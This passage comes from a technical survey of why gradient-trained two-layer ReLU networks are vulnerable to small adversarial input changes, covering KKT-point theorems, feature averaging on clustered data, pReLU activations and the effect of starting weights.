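Under the KKT conditions, each neuron's weights are a combination of the training inputs. If a neuron's outgoing weight is positive (a positive neuron), this combination adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones. For a negative neuron, it does the reverse. The proof considers a positive example from which the attacker subtracts z. The argument for a negative example is the same with the signs reversed.

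The first step shows that every y_i f(x_i; θ) is exactly 1. Suppose it were greater than 1 on some positive example. Its λ_i would then be zero, so the example would not appear in any neuron's weights. Its output would have to come from its overlap with other inputs, which is at most p + 1 for each of them, with the 1 coming from the bias. To produce an output above 1, some other example r would need a total coefficient greater than 1/(m(p + 1)), which is at least 3/(d + 1). But r contributes d + 1 times this coefficient to its own output, and interference from the other examples can cancel at most two thirds of that. The output on r would then also be greater than 1, so λ_r would be zero, contradicting its large coefficient. (A separate argument covers the case where r belongs to the other class.)

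In the second step, the attack moves the input against y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m, which does not increase the value of any positive neuron before the ReLU. This is because each training input in the neuron's weights has squared length d, while its overlaps with all the other inputs add up to less than mp, which is smaller than d.

The third step shows that the attack activates the negative neurons enough to flip the prediction. These neurons may initially be inactive, but the KKT conditions limit how far below their thresholds they can be. The first part of the attack, with η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp), brings them all at least to their thresholds. The second part then makes them together subtract at least 2 more from the output, which lowers it from 1 to −1 or below.

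The bound on the length of z also comes from this last step. The network must output −1 on each of at least cm negative examples, so the coefficients in the negative neurons must add up to at least about cm/d. Moving the input by η times y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m raises these neurons' combined contribution by roughly ηcm, so an η of order 1/(cm) is enough. The sum has length about √(md) because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, and multiplying this length by η gives a bound of order √(d/(c²m)).

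In the first network of the worked example, the neurons are a distance of √d/2 from activating on each other's inputs. A KKT point cannot keep all the opposing neurons that far from their thresholds, because the same coefficients determine both the weights and the biases.

### Larger datasets and wider networks

Vardi and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that limits only the number of examples on the margin, those with y_i f(x_i; θ) = 1, rather than the size of the whole dataset. The other examples have λ_i = 0, so they do not affect the weights. The dataset can then be arbitrarily large, and inputs off the margin can have any length or form clusters. This version guarantees a small attack only for the examples on the margin.

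In experiments, they tested whether the vulnerability extends beyond the theorem's conditions. They drew inputs at random from a sphere of radius √d, with d between 100 and 1,000, and assigned labels at random. The number of examples was d^0.5, d^0.8, d, d^1.2 or d^1.5, which for d = 1,000 ranges from about 32 to about 32,000. Only d^0.5 grows at roughly the rate the theorem allows for random inputs.

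The researchers trained networks of 1,000 neurons with SGD on the exponential loss, in batches of up to 5,000 examples. Because gradients become tiny late in training, they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and stopped only when the loss fell below 10^(−30). They counted an example as on the margin if its correct-class output was within 10% of the smallest such output. They then moved all the margin examples along the direction given by the theorem, which they computed by summing over those examples only, and recorded the smallest distance that flipped the predicted class of every one.

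Averaged over five runs, this distance was much smaller than √d at every sample size. All the examples were on the margin when there were √d of them, and at least 92% were in the larger datasets. One small perturbation could therefore change the predictions of almost the whole training set, even with many more examples than dimensions.

In a second experiment, with as many examples as dimensions, they varied the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, and the distance hardly changed. This agrees with the theorem, which places no condition on width, although the datasets were again larger than the theorem allows.

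The labels in these experiments were random, so there was no pattern that could carry over to new data. Both the theorem and the experiments concern robustness at the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies robustness on new inputs for clustered data, the subject of the next section, and recovers the theorem by Vardi and colleagues as a special case.

The theorem also covers only two-layer networks and attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm. Vardi and colleagues expect the bound on the number of examples can be relaxed considerably, and leave deeper networks and other optimisers open.

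### When the limit is robust but training is slow to reach it

A larger parameter-space margin does not always make a network fragile. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a case where the KKT point is the most robust classifier possible. The data consist of two numbers, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1, and the network is

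f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

Training adjusts only the weights and biases of the two neurons. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient flow converges to the direction w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The limiting network's decision boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points.

As in the two-neuron network above, each neuron ends exactly at its threshold on the example of the opposite class. But with a single input dimension and one example in each class, an attacker cannot add up small effects from many inputs.

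Gradient descent reaches the same limit, but very slowly. Late in training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting parameters, while the denominator grows only as log t after t steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks in proportion to 1/log t for almost every starting point. If the numerator approaches 0.5 and the step size is 1, the boundary takes about e^50 (5 × 10²¹) steps to come within 0.01 of the best position. In simulations with standard initialisations, convergence was often slower than the theory predicts.

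The convergence rate matters because a theorem about the limit may not describe a network whose training stops earlier. Vardi notes that for some linear networks trained only to a fixed loss, such as 10^(−10), the scale of the starting parameters determines which norm training favours. The theorem on fragile KKT points gives no rate either, and the experiments that support it used a steadily rising learning rate to get close to the limit.

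The slow approach also helps reconcile the theorem with Lyu and Li's finding that longer training improved robustness. They compared a network with itself at an earlier stage of training, whereas Vardi and colleagues compare the limit of training with the most robust network they can construct. A network can become more robust as its parameter-space margin grows and still end up far easier to fool than another network that fits the same data.

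## ReLU networks on clustered data: accurate on new inputs but easily attacked

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient training can leave a two-layer ReLU network vulnerable to small changes in its own training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, by Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, shows that a network can be vulnerable in this way even when it predicts well on new inputs. When the data form well-separated clusters, gradient flow converges to networks that classify almost all new inputs correctly, but a small ℓ2 change along one fixed direction flips almost all of those predictions.

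### Clusters with nearly orthogonal centres

The data consist of k clusters. Cluster j has a centre μ_j of length √d and a label y_j, which is +1 or −1. To draw an input, pick one of the clusters at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at most 1, to every coordinate of its centre. Let p be the largest absolute dot product between two different centres. Frei and colleagues assume that

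k(p + 4σ√d log d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d log d + 1)/10.

The term 4σ√d log d accounts for the effect of noise on the dot product of two inputs. Two inputs from the same cluster have a dot product of at least about d, while two from different clusters have a dot product close to zero. The condition keeps the dot products between clusters small enough that their sum over all k clusters is at most a tenth of the dot product within a cluster.

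This condition is hard to meet when the clusters are wide. With 10,000 dimensions and orthogonal centres, it allows 26 clusters if σ = 0.01, but if σ = 1, even two clusters would need about 1.4 million dimensions. As the dimension d grows, the number of clusters can grow roughly as √d for random centres with σ = 1, and roughly in proportion to d for orthogonal centres with σ = 1/√d.

Only the cluster centres have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can contain far more examples than dimensions. The theorem by Vardi and colleagues corresponds to the limit σ → 0, where each cluster shrinks to a single point.

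### Accuracy on new inputs

Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow converges to a KKT point of the margin problem. The first result is that if there are at least k(log d)² training examples, with high probability every KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly. The error rate falls faster than any inverse power of d as d grows. For k = 25 clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions, the theorem requires about 2,100 examples.

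This is close to the smallest number any method could use, because no method can infer the label of a cluster that has no training examples. The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of examples, and this limit grows faster than any power of d. With exponentially many examples, the noise would move some of them next to the centre of a cluster with the opposite label, and fitting those would amount to fitting label noise.

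The theorem does not depend on the number of neurons. A network with many more neurons than training examples can fit the data in different ways, including some that fail on new inputs. Implicit regularisation helps here by keeping gradient flow from converging to the solutions that fail.

Each neuron's weights at a KKT point are again a combination of training inputs. For each positive cluster, Frei and colleagues take the coefficients of its examples in all the positive neurons, multiply each by the neuron's outgoing weight, and add them up. They show that every total lies between about 0.28/d and 1.32/d, so no cluster's total is more than about five times another's. The same holds for negative clusters in the negative neurons. A new input has a large dot product only with training inputs from its own cluster, so that cluster's total determines the sign of the output.

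### One direction that flips almost every prediction

A robust network for these data needs only one neuron per cluster, each with a negative bias, as in the robust network for orthogonal inputs. Frei and colleagues give neuron j the incoming weights 4μ_j/d, the bias −2 and the outgoing weight y_j. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is 4 − 2 = 2 at the centre of its own cluster and near −2 at the other centres. With high probability, no change of length up to √d/8 to a new input switches a neuron on or off, so the prediction stays the same. No classifier can tolerate changes larger than this by more than a constant factor.

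Gradient flow does not find such a network when there are many clusters. Let c be the share of clusters in the smaller class. For every KKT point there is a vector

z = η(y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k), with η > 0,

whose length is at most of order √(d/(c²k)). Subtracting z from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones flips the prediction on almost all new inputs. If both classes have a constant share of the clusters, the length is of order √(d/k), which is a vanishing fraction of √d as the number of clusters grows.

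The direction of z depends only on the centres and their labels, so an attacker does not need the training set. They can estimate this direction from a separate labelled sample by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results.

A linear classifier shows where this weakness comes from. If the centres are orthogonal, the classifier with weights w = (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k)/d outputs +1 or −1 at each centre, matching its label. Since w has length √(k/d), each centre is √(d/k) from the decision boundary. For 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, this distance is 20, whereas the network with one neuron per cluster requires a change of 50 to bring its output at a centre to zero.

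The linear classifier responds to movement along all 25 centre directions. An attacker can move the input by 4 along each, and because these moves are perpendicular, their combined length is only 20. Near a given input, the robust network responds to movement along just one direction, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading the change across several.

The ReLU networks that gradient flow finds share this sensitivity, even though they are not linear. Every cluster contributes a component of similar size to the neurons of its class, a property that also makes the networks accurate. Their outputs on typical new inputs are at most 2 in absolute value. Once the attack has brought the opposing neurons to their thresholds, moving further along z changes the output at a rate of at least order c√(k/d), so a short move reverses the output's sign.

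Accuracy on noisy inputs does not reveal this vulnerability. When σ = 1, the noise in a typical input has length about √d, which is longer than the attack when k is large. But the noise points in a random direction, so its component along z has a standard deviation of only 1.

The constant is large, as in the theorem by Vardi and colleagues. Even in the most favourable limit, the proof gives an attack length of about 18√(d/k) for classes of equal size, which is below √d only if there are more than 324 clusters. The theorem therefore shows how vulnerability scales, but it does not determine how large the attack must be on a dataset with ten clusters.

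### Comparison with the nearest neighbour

Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Frei and colleagues compare it with the trained network on tight clusters (σ = 1/√d). In 10,000 dimensions with orthogonal centres, two inputs from the same cluster are about 1.4 apart, and two from different clusters are about 141 apart. The nearest-neighbour rule is accurate on new inputs, and an attacker must move an input by about 70 to change the predicted label.

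This rule also fits every training example exactly, so the exact fit doesn't explain the network's fragility, which comes from how the network combines the clusters. In regression with noisy targets, by contrast, fitting the noise was enough to cause harm.

### How gradient descent averages the clusters

Frei and colleagues' theorem describes the limit of training, which can take extremely long to approach. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) follow gradient descent from its first step and find the same weakness after a finite number of steps. They assume exactly orthogonal centres and noise with σ = 1. Their network has equal numbers of positive and negative neurons with fixed outgoing weights. Training starts from very small random values and adjusts the incoming weights and biases to reduce the logistic loss.

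After the first step, every positive neuron is active on every positive example and stays active. Under the logistic loss, an example whose output is further in the correct direction has a smaller gradient, so it contributes less to the next update and the others catch up. Each positive example therefore adds about the same amount to every positive neuron. Since the clusters contain similar numbers of examples, each positive neuron's weights end up containing all the positive centres in nearly equal proportions, while the noise in individual examples mostly averages out. The negative centres contribute almost nothing to these weights.

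Up to a scale factor, the result is close to a network with just two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x),

where S₊ is the sum of the positive centres and S₋ the sum of the negative ones. Li and colleagues call this the feature-averaging network. Min and Vidal had conjectured in 2024 that gradient flow leads to it, and the theorem confirms this in a slightly different setting, where the outgoing weights are fixed.

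Like the two-neuron KKT point in the previous section, this network is only as robust as a linear classifier, and its decision boundary is again at distance √(d/k) from a cluster centre. For classes of equal size, Li and colleagues prove that a change of length 4√(d/k) flips the trained network's prediction on almost every new input. The constant 4 is much smaller than the 18 in the proof about KKT points.

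Li and colleagues' analysis has stricter conditions in other respects. The number of dimensions must be at least of order k^10, which is ten billion for ten clusters, and the number of examples at least of order k^7. They chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and note that weaker ones may be enough. The result holds from about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, up to a number of steps that grows exponentially with √k, apart from logarithmic factors.

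### What finer labels change

The averaging happens because the two-class loss does not reward the network for telling clusters of the same class apart. Li and colleagues therefore study training with each example labelled by its cluster. The network has k outputs, each with its own small group of neurons, and training minimises the standard cross-entropy loss for k classes. To recover a two-class prediction, they add up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones.

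With these labels, only examples from cluster j raise output j, while examples from other clusters lower it or leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that the neurons for output j align with the single centre μ_j. The resulting two-class predictions are accurate and withstand input changes of order √d, the best possible order.

The table compares the distances for orthogonal centres, calculated from the formulas. Each value is the smallest change to a cluster centre after which the prediction is no longer correct. The last row assumes that training has made the outputs large, so that the largest output decides the class.

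| Network | Distance | 10 clusters, d = 3,072 | 25 clusters, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-averaging | √(d/k) | 17.5 | 20 |
| One neuron per cluster, bias −2 | √d/2 | 27.7 | 50 |
| One output per cluster | √(d/2) | 39.2 | 70.7 |

A network can fit the finer cluster labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues construct one in which the neuron for cluster j has weights equal to μ_j plus the sum of all centres in the same class. It predicts the cluster labels with almost no loss, but an input change of order √(d/k) still flips its two-class predictions. Gradient descent does not end at this network, although it fits the labels. The implicit regularisation of gradient descent thus favours a robust solution when training uses cluster labels, but a fragile one when it uses only the two class labels.

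### Experiments on synthetic data and images

Li and colleagues tested this with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five in each class, and 1,000 training examples. The two-class network had ten neurons and trained for 100 steps. They measured the cosine of the angle between each neuron's weights and each centre, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones. An exact average of five orthogonal centres has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. The neurons in the two-class network resembled such averages, with nearly equal cosines for all the centres of their own class and much lower ones for the rest. In the network trained on cluster labels, each output's weights aligned with only one centre.

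The averaging remained when the training set was increased to 50,000 examples, when the longest centre was more than twice as long as the shortest, and when the noise was half or twice as strong relative to the centres. It depended on small learning rates and small starting weights. These tests measured the weights rather than resistance to attacks, so they do not show that larger learning rates or starting weights make the network more robust.

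They also tried adversarial training on the same data, with ℓ2 attacks of radius 20 and 40. The larger radius, which is close to half the distance between two cluster centres, gave the more robust network. Its neurons separated the clusters to some extent, though less clearly than those of the network trained on cluster labels. It was much more robust than the ordinary two-class network but slightly less so than the one trained on cluster labels.

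To test this on real images, the researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took an 18-layer network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer ReLU network and trained only those two layers. With two labels, the weights again combined the average features of the five classes in each group, whereas training with all ten labels mostly kept the classes' features separate. Because the earlier layers were not retrained, this experiment shows averaging only at the end of a deep network.

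In another test, they trained 18-layer networks from scratch with either two or ten labels. The two labels were the same merged groups on CIFAR-10, and odd and even digits on MNIST. The networks trained with ten labels stayed more accurate as the ℓ2 attack radius grew, even though the comparison used only their two-class predictions. This agrees with the theory but does not prove that separating the features caused the gain, because ten labels also give the network more information about every image.

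Li and colleagues relate their result to earlier work in which networks used detailed annotations of an object's parts to learn to recognise those parts before classifying the object. These networks were also more robust. Finer labels are limited as a defence, however, because in many tasks such annotations are expensive or nobody knows the relevant clusters.

### Are the data too artificial?

Real data rarely form Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of equal length. Frei and colleagues argue that assuming well-separated clusters isolates the effect of gradient training. Robust networks exist for such data, so the failure to find one is due to training. If inputs with opposite labels were close together, no classifier could be robust, however it was trained.

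This is a good reason to separate the clusters, but it does not justify making their centres nearly orthogonal. Orthogonality has a large effect of its own, because it excludes data in which one strong feature separates the classes by a wide margin. The squared components of k orthogonal centres along any unit vector add up to at most d, so at least one centre has a component no larger than √(d/k). Every linear classifier through the origin therefore has at least one centre within √(d/k) of its boundary.

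On these data, gradient training thus gives a ReLU network robustness of the same order as the best linear classifier's, although the network could represent a much more robust classifier. If the classes instead differed in one strong feature, a case the theorem does not cover, a linear classifier could be robust, and behaving like one would do less harm to the network's robustness.

The experiments don't settle this question either. Li and colleagues varied the cosine between the centres, but only up to 0.009. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.018, so even the least orthogonal centres they tested were closer to orthogonal than random ones. The image experiments are better evidence that the effect extends beyond ideal clusters, because the CIFAR-10 classes were not constructed to meet the theorem's conditions.

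The assumptions also imply that, with high probability, a linear classifier can separate the two classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier can separate the classes.

### Why extra width does not help

The finding that width makes no difference may seem to conflict with *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), which proves that fitting noisy data smoothly requires many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is smaller for smoother models. Suppose there are n training examples in d dimensions, with inputs scaled to length about 1, and a class of models with p parameters of reasonable size. Any model in the class that fits the targets more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic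 factors. Fitting the data exactly generally takes about n parameters, but doing so with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function nearly constant on most inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters can be treated as roughly e^p separate functions, so the probability that any of them fits the labels is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

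*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) obtains the same rate with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, so the bound is more informative about scaling than about how large a particular network must be.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their result with earlier experiments on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. If the 60,000 images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, their law implies that a robust model needs about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, which used adversarial training, accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

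Their theorem shows that having enough parameters is necessary for robustness. A model class with too few parameters contains no smooth model that fits the noisy data, so no training method can find one. Adding parameters removes this obstacle, but it does not ensure that gradient descent finds a smooth model rather than a less smooth one that also fits.

This obstacle doesn't arise on the clustered data because the labels contain no noise. With 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the robust network with one neuron per cluster has about 250,000 parameters. For 10,000 training examples, nd is 100 million, 400 times that number. Wider networks can also represent this robust solution, but every KKT point they can converge to is sensitive to all the cluster directions. Bubeck and Sellke recognise that their argument needs noise, since without it a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model could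 exist. They suggest that a version without noise would have to consider how learning algorithms behave, as Frei and colleagues and Li and colleagues do.

Width can still matter when the training objective rewards robustness. Li and colleagues used 100 neurons instead of ten for adversarial training on the synthetic clusters because this method needed a wider network to perform at its best.

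## What makes gradient-trained ReLU networks more or less robust

When a class consists of several clusters, gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network tends to produce neurons that combine all of them, and small changes to the input can then flip the prediction. Whether this happens depends on the activation function, the geometry of the data, the starting weights and the length of training. A different activation function can remove the weakness on the same data. Smaller starting weights remove a separate weakness, in directions where the training data have no component.

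### An activation that suppresses weak matches

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two-layer architecture but replace the ReLU. Their network has no biases, and neuron j adds

v_j × max(0, w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖₂^(p−1)

to the output, where the user chooses the power p. They call this the polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the neuron's output is the ReLU's output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the ReLU's output, while an input parallel to them produces all of it.

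The data are the clusters of the previous section with all distances divided by √d. The k orthogonal centres now have length 1 instead of √d, and the noise in an input has length about σ. The decision boundary of the feature-averaging network is therefore at distance 1/√k from each centre.

Suppose a network has one neuron per cluster, with weights equal to the cluster's centre and an outgoing weight equal to its label. At a positive centre the output is 1. An attacker lowers the input's component along this centre by a and raises its components along m negative centres by b each, so the output becomes (1 − a)^p − m·b^p. Bringing it to zero requires b = (1 − a)/m^(1/p), and the squared length of the change is

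a² + m^(1 − 2/p) × (1 − a)².

With p = 1, the factor in front of (1 − a)² is 1/m, so spreading the change over many negative clusters makes it shorter. The factor is 1 at p = 2 and grows with m for larger p. For p ≥ 2, the attacker therefore gains nothing by using more than one negative cluster, and the shortest successful change goes halfway to that cluster's centre, a distance of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

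The table gives the distance from a centre to the decision boundary for classes with equal numbers of clusters, calculated in the same way.

| Network | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-averaging ReLU network | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no bias | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, negative bias | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One pReLU neuron per cluster, p ≥ 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

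Robustness therefore requires both separate neurons and a way to stop many weak responses from adding up. The power p prevents this accumulation without a bias.

Min and Vidal prove that for p ≥ 2, the network with one pReLU neuron per cluster withstands changes of length up to nearly 0.71 on almost all new inputs. The feature-averaging network fails at lengths just above 1/√k. Both networks classify almost all unchanged inputs correctly when d/σ² is much larger than k² log k. The proofs are for networks with weights set by hand, so they do not show which network training reaches.

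### Neuron alignment

When a network starts from very small weights, training has two phases. In the first, the outputs are close to zero, so the loss is nearly the same for every example. The neurons turn towards particular directions while their weights stay small, which is called neuron alignment. In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow but hardly change direction, and the loss falls.

Min and Vidal analyse the first phase for a training set that contains only the cluster centres. They show that a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards a weighted sum of the centres on which it is active. The sum adds positive centres and subtracts negative ones, each weighted in proportion to cos^(p−1) of its angle with the neuron.

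Suppose a positive neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two positive centres and is inactive on all the others.

- With p = 1, both centres have the same weight. The neuron turns towards their sum, and its cosines approach 0.71 and 0.71.
- With p = 2, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. The weighted sum is parallel to the neuron, which doesn't turn at all.
- With p = 3, the weights are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. The nearer centre pulls more strongly than the neuron's current direction requires, so the neuron turns towards it. This makes the pull even more uneven, and the neuron ends up aligned with that centre alone.

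A power p above 2 thus turns a small initial lead into a complete one, whereas the ordinary ReLU (p = 1) removes it. Min and Vidal prove a corresponding result for any number of clusters. When p = 1, a neuron close to the average direction of its class stays close throughout the first phase, but when p is at least 3, a neuron that starts away from the average never gets close to it.

The power p cannot be too large either, because training then makes almost no progress from a random start. In 1,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given centre. The extra factor in the activation is then about 0.001 for p = 3, but about 3 × 10^(−14) for p = 10.

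From this analysis, Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small random weights leads to the feature-averaging network for p = 1 and to the network with one cluster per neuron for moderate p ≥ 3. They tested this with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, using SGD, 2,000 neurons and starting weights of about 10^(−7). The neurons that contributed most to the output aligned with the two class averages for p = 1 and with all ten cluster centres for p = 3. The p = 3 network was much more robust to ℓ2 attacks. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network (p = 1) became more vulnerable, while the pReLU network remained robust.

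### From conjecture to theorem

Min and Vidal (2025) supplied the proof for p > 2 a year later, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, here the same clustered data.) They show that gradient flow on the squared loss, without adversarial examples, learns a network whose output differs from that of the network with one cluster per neuron by at most order σ² on any input of length 1. The trained network withstands ℓ2 changes of length up to 0.71 minus a term of order σ^(2/p). For p = 3, halving this term requires noise about 2.8 times smaller.

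The proof follows the two phases. In the first, each neuron turns towards the centre of its own class that was nearest in angle at the start. In the second, the aligned neurons grow. Let z be the total squared length of the weights of all neurons aligned with a given centre. Apart from small errors due to noise, z changes at the rate z(1 − z), so it grows exponentially while it is small and then levels off at 1, the value needed to fit the target. Neurons that start at more than 90 degrees to every centre of their class stay small and have almost no effect.

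The starting conditions are strict. Each neuron's incoming weight vector must have a norm equal to the absolute value of its outgoing weight, and this norm must be of order σ^(8k), up to logarithmic factors. With σ = 0.1 and k = 10 clusters, that is 10^(−80). Each cluster centre also needs at least one neuron of the right sign that starts closer to it than to any other centre by a fixed margin. Random weights fail this condition in high dimensions because they are almost equally far from all the centres.

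Min and Vidal's theorem applies only after an initial period in which the particular training examples determine which centre a randomly started neuron approaches. In their simulations, gradient descent from random weights nevertheless reached the same robust network, though the neurons took longer to align with the centres than when the researchers first nudged each one slightly towards a randomly chosen centre.

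### What the geometry of the data allows

No classifier can be robust to perturbations much larger than 0.71 on these data. A positive and a negative cluster centre are √2 apart, so their midpoint is √2/2 ≈ 0.71 from each. Whichever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two clusters, so an attacker can cause an error by moving an input from that cluster's centre to the midpoint.

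The same reasoning covers any number of clusters. If every positive centre has at least one midpoint with a negative centre where the classifier outputs a negative label, all the positive clusters are vulnerable. Otherwise, some positive centre has only positively labelled midpoints with the negative centres, so all the negative clusters are vulnerable. The argument still holds when the same noise vector is added to every point. Every classifier's error rate under attacks of this length is therefore at least the share of inputs in the class with fewer clusters.

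Min and Vidal also prove that the classifier that is most accurate on unchanged inputs is nearly as robust as this limit permits. It behaves almost like a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest cluster centre. These data therefore impose no trade-off between accuracy and robustness that would explain a fragile network.

How much robustness a ReLU network loses through feature averaging depends on the number of clusters, k. Feature averaging gives a distance of 1/√k, and the upper limit is 1/√2. With one cluster per class (k = 2), the two are equal, so averaging does not reduce robustness. The limit is 2.2 times the network's distance with ten clusters and 7.1 times with 100.

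### Whether the positive and negative theorems conflict

The positive theorem covers almost the same data as Frei and colleagues' theorem on fragile ReLU networks, but the network and the training differ. The table also includes Li and colleagues' result that gradient descent leads to feature averaging. Distances in the last row are scaled so that centres have length 1.

| | Frei and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Min and Vidal (2025) |
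|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU with biases | ReLU with biases | pReLU with p > 2, no biases |
| Cluster centres | nearly orthogonal | orthogonal | orthogonal |
| Loss | exponential or logistic | logistic | squared |
| Starting weights | any that lead to a low loss | very small, random | extremely small, with a neuron near each centre |
| Training time | infinite | finite | finite |
| ℓ2 change that flips most predictions | order 1/√k | order 1/√k | close to 0.71 |

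The negative theorems cover only the ReLU and the positive theorem covers only powers above 2, so they do not contradict each other. The activation is also the most likely cause of the different outcomes. Like Min and Vidal, Li and colleagues start from small weights and stop after a finite time, yet Li and colleagues' ReLU network averages the clusters. The loss matters little in the first phase, because the squared, logistic and exponential losses all pull the neurons in the same directions while the outputs are near zero. The alignment result therefore holds for all three. Min and Vidal chose the squared loss because it makes the second phase easier to analyse.

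A further experiment shows that the change in robustness comes from training, not from a richer set of functions. Without the division by ‖w_j‖₂^(p−1), the network can still represent the same functions, because rescaling the outgoing weights makes up for the missing factor. Min and Vidal trained both versions with p = 3 on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The version with the division became about as robust as the most accurate classifier, while the other fitted the training data perfectly but was not robust.

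### Weights that training never changes

The clustered-data attack moves an input along a combination of cluster centres, which are directions in which the training data have large components. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study attacks in directions orthogonal to the subspace that contains the training data.

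The analysis assumes that all inputs lie in a linear subspace and that q of the d dimensions are orthogonal to it. The network has h ReLU neurons without biases, and gradient descent or SGD on the logistic loss trains only their incoming weights. As in linear regression, every update stays in the span of the training inputs, so the component of each neuron's weights orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

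These leftover weights have no effect on inputs in the subspace, but they do affect an input that an attacker has moved out of it. Under a standard initialisation, each incoming weight has variance 1/d and each outgoing weight is 1/√h or −1/√h. The slope of the output in the unused directions is then about

√(share of neurons active at the input × q/d).

If half the neurons are active and 80% of the dimensions are unused, the estimated slope is about 0.63, however large d is. Melamed and colleagues prove that the true slope is very unlikely to be more than a factor of √2 below this estimate.

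An input with 100,000 features of size about 1 has length 316. If the network's output there is 1 and its slope is 0.63, a change of length about 1.6 might flip the prediction. The slope alone does not prove this, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a specific attack. For an input with a positive output, they add up the leftover weights of all the negative neurons, subtract those of all the positive neurons, and move the input in the resulting direction. With enough unused dimensions, the leftover weights of different neurons are nearly orthogonal, so the move raises the pre-ReLU value of every negative neuron and of no positive neuron.

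The attack direction is the same for every input in the subspace, apart from its sign, and the attack also works on new inputs. The proven bound on the perturbation's length is weaker than the estimate from the slope. If a quarter of the neurons are active with the opposing sign, the bound in this example is about 51 times the output. The proof also needs the number of unused dimensions, q, to be at least 32(h − 1) log(h²d), which is about 66,000 for only 100 neurons.

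In other respects, Melamed and colleagues make weaker assumptions than Vardi and colleagues, whose theorem limits the number of training examples and their overlaps and describes only the limit of training. Their only assumption about the training inputs is that they lie in the subspace. Their perturbation is also harder to justify as a real change of class, because it moves the input away from all the data, including every example of the class that the network now predicts.

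### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The leftover weights come from the start of training, so smaller starting weights reduce them. Dividing the standard deviation of the starting weights by 10 divides the slope in the unused directions by 10. Melamed and colleagues prove that a standard deviation of 1/(d√2), instead of the usual 1/√d, keeps this slope below 1/√d. This suggests that when the output is 1, a successful attack must have length at least about √d, which is the length of the input itself.

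An ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) has a similar effect. The penalty is the only term in the loss that acts on the leftover weights, and it multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, they shrink by 0.1% per step. For 10,000 features, about 4,950 steps reduce them as much as the smaller initialisation does. A penalty can therefore offset a large initialisation, but only if training runs long enough.

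Both results bound the slope at the input, which is evidence of robustness but does not guarantee it. They cover only the unused directions. Small starting weights do not prevent feature averaging, since Li and colleagues show that it occurs in networks that start with small weights.

Whether training makes a pReLU network robust depends partly on small starting weights. In Min and Vidal's test with 20 clusters, the network with p = 3 was robust when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.5, it classified every training example correctly but was not robust. Min and Vidal connect this to the result by Melamed and colleagues, since clustered data with little noise nearly lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

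### How long the limit takes to arrive

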